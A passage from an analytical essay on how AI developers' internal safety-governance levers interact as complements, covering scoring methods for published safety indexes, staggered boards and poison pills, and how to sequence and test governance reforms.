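| Geometric mean | Each lever adds more when the others are stronger | A single zero cancels everything |
| Minimum | Only the weakest lever matters | Other improvements get no credit |
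| Required combination | Some levers count only together | Someone has to know which ones |

For three scores, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product. It ranks companies in the order of the share of dangerous releases they stop if every step toward stopping a release has to succeed, as in the five-step model, and the scores are the steps' success rates. Where levers depend less on each other, it penalizes low scores too much. The company without a budget gets 0 on both the geometric mean and the minimum, but in the three-lever example a veto and an information right without a budget stop 40 percent of dangerous releases.

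*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Each company's overall score is a weighted average across the criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33 and Cohere last with 8. The scores cover written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. They also date quickly. Anthropic's score, for example, is for a May 2025 policy that it replaced in February 2026.

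OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90 percent for having a board committee that oversees decisions about risk (the SSC, in OpenAI's case). But OpenAI scored 75 percent on reporting risks to senior managers and the board, while Naver scored 10. A committee can do little about risks that aren't reported to it, so Naver's is probably much less useful than its score suggests. Under the published weights, the committee still adds 2.25 points to each company's total, which is more than a fifth of Naver's overall score of 10. Raising Naver's reporting score to 75 percent would add about half a point to its total, and a company with no board committee to read the reports would gain just as much from the same improvement.

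Requiring a combination of levers would separate the two. If a board committee counted only when the company also scored at least 50 percent for reporting, OpenAI would be the only one of the twelve to get credit. If the company also needed at least 50 percent for internal audit, no company would get credit, because OpenAI scored zero on that lever. OpenAI's 75 percent for reporting deserves some caution because it mainly reflects reports to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without that group.

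The choice of method can even change which developer ranks first. The geometric means below use the rounded scores for the four areas Stelling and colleagues assessed: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process.

| Company | Scores in the four areas (%) | Overall score | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26, 21, 41, 49 | 34 | 32 | 21 |
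| OpenAI | 32, 28, 38, 35 | 33 | 33 | 28 |
| Microsoft | 7, 13, 28, 25 | 18 | 16 | 7 |
| Amazon | 11, 16, 23, 21 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| xAI | 22, 21, 5, 16 | 16 | 14 | 5 |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic on both alternatives because its scores are more even. When companies are ranked by their lowest score, xAI drops from joint eighth among the twelve to joint last. But a geometric mean of all 65 criteria would be useless because every company would get zero, since none commits not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Multiplying scores makes sense only for items that a company cannot do without, and few long checklists consist entirely of those.

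The assessment allows for substitutes in a few places. For example, a company can earn credit for keeping its models secure either by describing and testing its own measures or through strong outside verification, and only the higher score counts. The assessment has no similar rule for complements.

Interactions also complicate one of the study's more hopeful findings. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. This calculation assumes that each practice would work as well at the company that copied it. For governance, that company would combine G42's management risk committee, Anthropic's risk officer and outside trust, and OpenAI's advisory group and board committee. These might reinforce each other, in which case 54 percent is too low, or they might leave nobody clearly responsible for a decision.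 Stelling and colleagues caution that practices may not transfer from one company to another.

### Expert judgment in the AI Safety Index

Another way to handle interactions is to let experts judge each company as a whole. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators. Reviewers could weight the indicators within each area as they saw fit, which let them take account of levers that exist but may not work in practice. Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

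This kind of judgment is hard to check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, and readers can't see how much a reviewer took off for a missing complement. The overall grade also doesn't account for interactions between the six areas, because it is a plain average of their grades. A company with an A in five areas and an F in existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks, would average 3.33 out of 4.3, or about a B+.

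By average grade, Anthropic led with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. If companies were ranked by their lowest grade instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie with a D+, both for existential safety. Google DeepMind would follow with a D, and the other six companies would tie with an F. Meta, which averaged 1.32, would rank level with Mistral, which averaged 0.33. Ranking by lowest grade would draw attention to the industry's weakest area but give Meta no credit for everything it does better.

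Averages are simple, and a company's score rises when it improves anything, which matters if the purpose is to put pressure on companies. But averages also reward whatever is easiest to improve, so a company that wants a better grade may write a committee into its policy and never staff it. The best remedy is probably to publish every item alongside the total, as Stelling and colleagues do, so that readers can check whether the levers a company scores well on have what they need to work.

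### Staggered boards and poison pills

Corporate governance researchers faced the same problem two decades ago. In 2003, Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick published an index that gave American companies one point for each of 24 provisions that weaken shareholders' power. A later index by Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues kept six of them, again at one point each, even though two of the six, poison pills and staggered boards, have a much larger effect together than separately.

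A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if an unwelcome bidder acquires more than a certain stake. The new shares dilute the bidder's holding so badly that no sensible bidder triggers the pill. But the board can cancel a pill, so a bidder can try to replace the directors at the next annual meeting and have the new board cancel it. A staggered board delays this because only a third of its directors face election each year, so the bidder has to win at two successive annual meetings to gain a majority. *Current US Debate (2016)*, a casebook chapter, explains that Delaware law lets a board keep its pill for as long as it likes, even if its only reason is that the price is too low.

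A staggered board alone would not stop a bidder from buying a majority of the shares, and a poison pill alone blocks the bidder only until the next board election. A bidder facing both must wait at least a year and keep the offer open through two elections.

Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, studied hostile bids from 1996 to 2000. They called a staggered board effective if a bidder had no way around it. No bidder won control at the ballot box against such a board, and targets with one stayed independent 61 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for other targets. They also found that most companies had adopted their staggered boards before changes in takeover law made them so strong. Shareholders had accepted the provision when it did little, and it later became one of the most powerful in the company's charter even though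 its wording stayed the same.

The 27-point gap shows roughly what a staggered board adds when a pill is available, since nearly any board can adopt a pill at short notice. It does not measure an interaction, because the study has no comparable group of companies without access to a pill. Companies with staggered boards may also have differed in other ways. The argument that staggered boards and pills are complements therefore depends more on how they work than on the percentages, but the mechanism is unusually clear.

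Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that the combination reduced the returns of shareholders in target companies by 8 to 10 percent. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* argues that managers who have lost one election over a bid should not be able to keep blocking it with the two defenses together unless shareholders have explicitly agreed. Gordon, in *Takeover defenses work. Is that such a bad thing?*, did not find it shocking that defenses do what companies adopt them to do.

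The history gives AI developers reason to watch old clauses, because a clause's effect can change with a company's other defenses. Anthropic's board will become staggered when its founders' special share ends, and how much this matters will depend on what other defenses the company has by then. An index that gave the clause one point would not reflect any change in its effect.

### Why one change at a time can stall

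Costs make the order of reforms matter even more. Suppose, as in the two-lever example, that each percentage point is worth one unit, the veto costs 15 units, and the information right costs 20. Suppose also that the budget costs 15.

| Package | Releases stopped (%) | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 2 | 15 | −13 |
| Information right | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Budget | 8 | 15 | −7 |
| Veto and information right | 40 | 35 | 5 |
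| Veto and budget | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| Information right and budget | 20 | 35 | −15 |
| All three | 80 | 50 | 30 |

A company that tried one lever at a time would again give up on each. Two of the three pairs do even worse, so a company that tried one of those pairs might conclude that combinations don't work either. Only the pair of the veto and the information right produces a net gain, and adding the budget to it gains 40 points for 15 units.

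Daniel Levinthal, a management scholar, studied this kind of trap in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). He simulated organizations with N features, each either present or absent, and made each feature's contribution to performance depend on K of the others. The organizations changed one feature at a time and kept the changes that improved their performance. When K was zero, they all reached the same best form wherever they started. When K was high, they got stuck at many different forms, depending on where they started. Levinthal compared performance to height on a landscape, where interactions create many peaks and an organization that only moves upward stops at a nearby one.

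There can be many peaks, meaning combinations that no single change would improve. A company with ten levers has 1,024 possible combinations, and if the value of every lever depended on all the others in a completely random way, about 93 of them would be peaks. Real levers are more predictable, because people usually know why one needs another. For example, they can work out that a veto needs evidence about the model under review without searching through a thousand combinations.

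In Levinthal's model, organizations with many interactions also failed more often when their environment changed, and those that survived had usually changed many features at once. An AI developer's environment changes quickly. For example, a set of levers designed around public releases may fit badly once the main danger comes from models that the company uses only internally.

The Matrix of Change is a planning tool that helps managers see such links before they start a reform. Erik Brynjolfsson, Amy Renshaw and Marshall Van Alstyne published it in 1997, using the case of a medical products manufacturer that gained little from its new flexible machines because workers kept to their old habits. Managers list their current practices along one side of a grid and the practices they want along another. Within each list, they mark each pair of practices with a plus if the two reinforce each other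 and a minus if they interfere. They also mark how well each new practice would fit with each old one, and the people affected rate how much every practice matters to them.

Many minuses in the third grid mean that old and new practices will clash during the transition, so a quick switch or a fresh start elsewhere may be better than gradual change. At an AI developer, the grid might show that a veto clashes with launch bonuses and with the custom of having product managers write the committee's briefings. An information right would remove the second clash but not the first. The tool depends entirely on the judgment of the people who fill it in, and plus and minus signs don't show how strong a link is.

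### Mistakes about interactions

People who fill in such a grid will get some of it wrong. *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes* (Siggelkow, 2002) finds that misjudging an interaction does more harm among complements than among substitutes.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why. A company decides how much to invest in two levers, x and y, and the value of its choice is

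10x + 10y − x²/2 − y²/2 + kxy,

where k measures the interaction. A manager who ignores the interaction invests 10 in each lever. If the levers are complements with k at 0.5, the best choice is 20 in each, which is worth 200, and the manager gets only 150. If they are substitutes with k at −0.5, the best choice is about 6.7 in each, which is worth 67, and the manager gets 50. The mistake costs 50 units with complements and 17 with substitutes. With complements, neglecting one lever makes the other look less useful, so the manager underinvests in both.

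Wrongly assuming complementarity can do more harm than wrongly assuming substitution. In the same example, a manager who takes complements for substitutes invests 6.7 in each lever and gets 111 instead of 200. One who takes substitutes for complements invests 20 in each and gets −200, because the company pays for so much duplicated protection. A developer that responds to every failure by adding another review team could make this second mistake. *Consequences of misspecified mental models* (Martignoni, Menon and Siggelkow, 2016) found in simulations that overlooking real links and imagining false ones have opposite effects on how widely managers search for better arrangements, and therefore on results.

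Siggelkow draws two lessons that also apply to safety levers. Companies should spend more on learning about interactions among complements than among substitutes. They should also be more careful about rewarding each division for its own results when the divisions' products are complements, because divisions rewarded this way ignore their effects on each other. If an AI developer judged its testing team only on the number of tests completed, the team would have little reason to deliver results in time for the committee's decision.

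Stronger interactions also make systems of complements more fragile, whereas they can make systems of substitutes more stable. In the three-lever example, a protected budget stops only 8 percent of dangerous releases by itself, but cutting it from the full set would lower the share stopped from 80 to 40 percent. The levers that look weakest in isolation may therefore need the most protection once the set is complete.

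### Choosing the next reform

A practical method starts with a list of what each lever needs in order to change a decision, and it doesn't require exact values for every combination. Lists of policy contents usually leave these needs out. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for example, lists conditions that would halt development separately from oversight of whether the company follows its policy, although a promise to halt means little if nobody outside management can tell that the conditions have arisen. The table draws on the cases of banks, NASA, Boeing and AI developers.

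| Lever | What it needs | How its absence would show |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Test results before the decision, and members whom managers cannot replace | The committee approves everything and never asks for more data |
| Information right | Accurate records, people with time to read them, and someone who can act | Warnings turn up in the files after an incident |
| Protected budget | A defined amount, and someone who can enforce it | The team's requests fail and it has nobody to appeal to |
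| Reporting line | Control over pay and dismissal by the same body | Staff report to the board but depend on a product manager for promotion |
| Protection from dismissal | A channel for concerns, and clear rules about whom staff may talk to | Staff tell friends about a problem and not the company |
| Internal audit | Written standards, and directors who respond | The same finding appears year after year |

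The next task is to find which need is missing. As in the search for a binding constraint, recent warnings are the best evidence. Someone outside the product teams could trace the last ten serious warnings and see where most of them stopped having any effect. If a company has few written warnings, the failure may come earlier in the process, because staff may not be looking for problems or may be afraid to write them down.

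Once a lever's missing need is known, the comparison should include at least three packages: the cheapest single reform, the lever together with whatever it lacks, and the full set. In the three-lever example, a company that already has the information right would gain 10 points from adding the budget alone, 30 from adding the veto alone, and 70 from adding both. Each costs 15 units. The budget looks like a waste on its own, so a company that can afford only one should adopt the veto first and plan for the budget to follow. Where managers have to agree to a package, its value should also reflect how likely they are to accept it.

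Nobody will know these values accurately, so it helps to ask how wrong an estimate can be before the choice changes. For a company that starts with nothing, the full set is better than the veto and information right alone as long as the full set stops more than 55 percent of dangerous releases. Someone who thinks the true figure is between 60 and 90 percent doesn't need a more precise estimate, but anyone who thinks it might be 45 percent would do better to begin with the pair and postpone the budget.

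The people who introduce a lever should name in advance a decision that would show it works. For a new committee, they could predict that within a year it will request at least one test that managers had not planned, and that the result will change a release date, a safeguard or the scope of a launch. Monthly meetings are a poor measure, because a committee with no influence can also hold them. The committee's veto may work mainly by deterrence, so the company should also keep early drafts of its release plans to show what managers changed before the committee reviewed them.

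The company can get an answer sooner by slipping ten mock release files with planted flaws into the committee's ordinary work over a year. A committee that catches only 2 percent of such flaws would miss all ten about 82 percent of the time, while one that catches 40 percent would do so less than 1 percent of the time. Ten cases are therefore enough to distinguish a committee that catches almost nothing from a useful one, but too few to detect small differences between good committees.

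The review should wait until the whole package has been running long enough to face some real decisions. If a developer introduces the veto in January and the information right in September, reviewers in June will find that the veto has achieved almost nothing and may recommend abolishing it. The review should also have a fixed deadline, because otherwise supporters of a failing lever can always say that it lacks one more complement.
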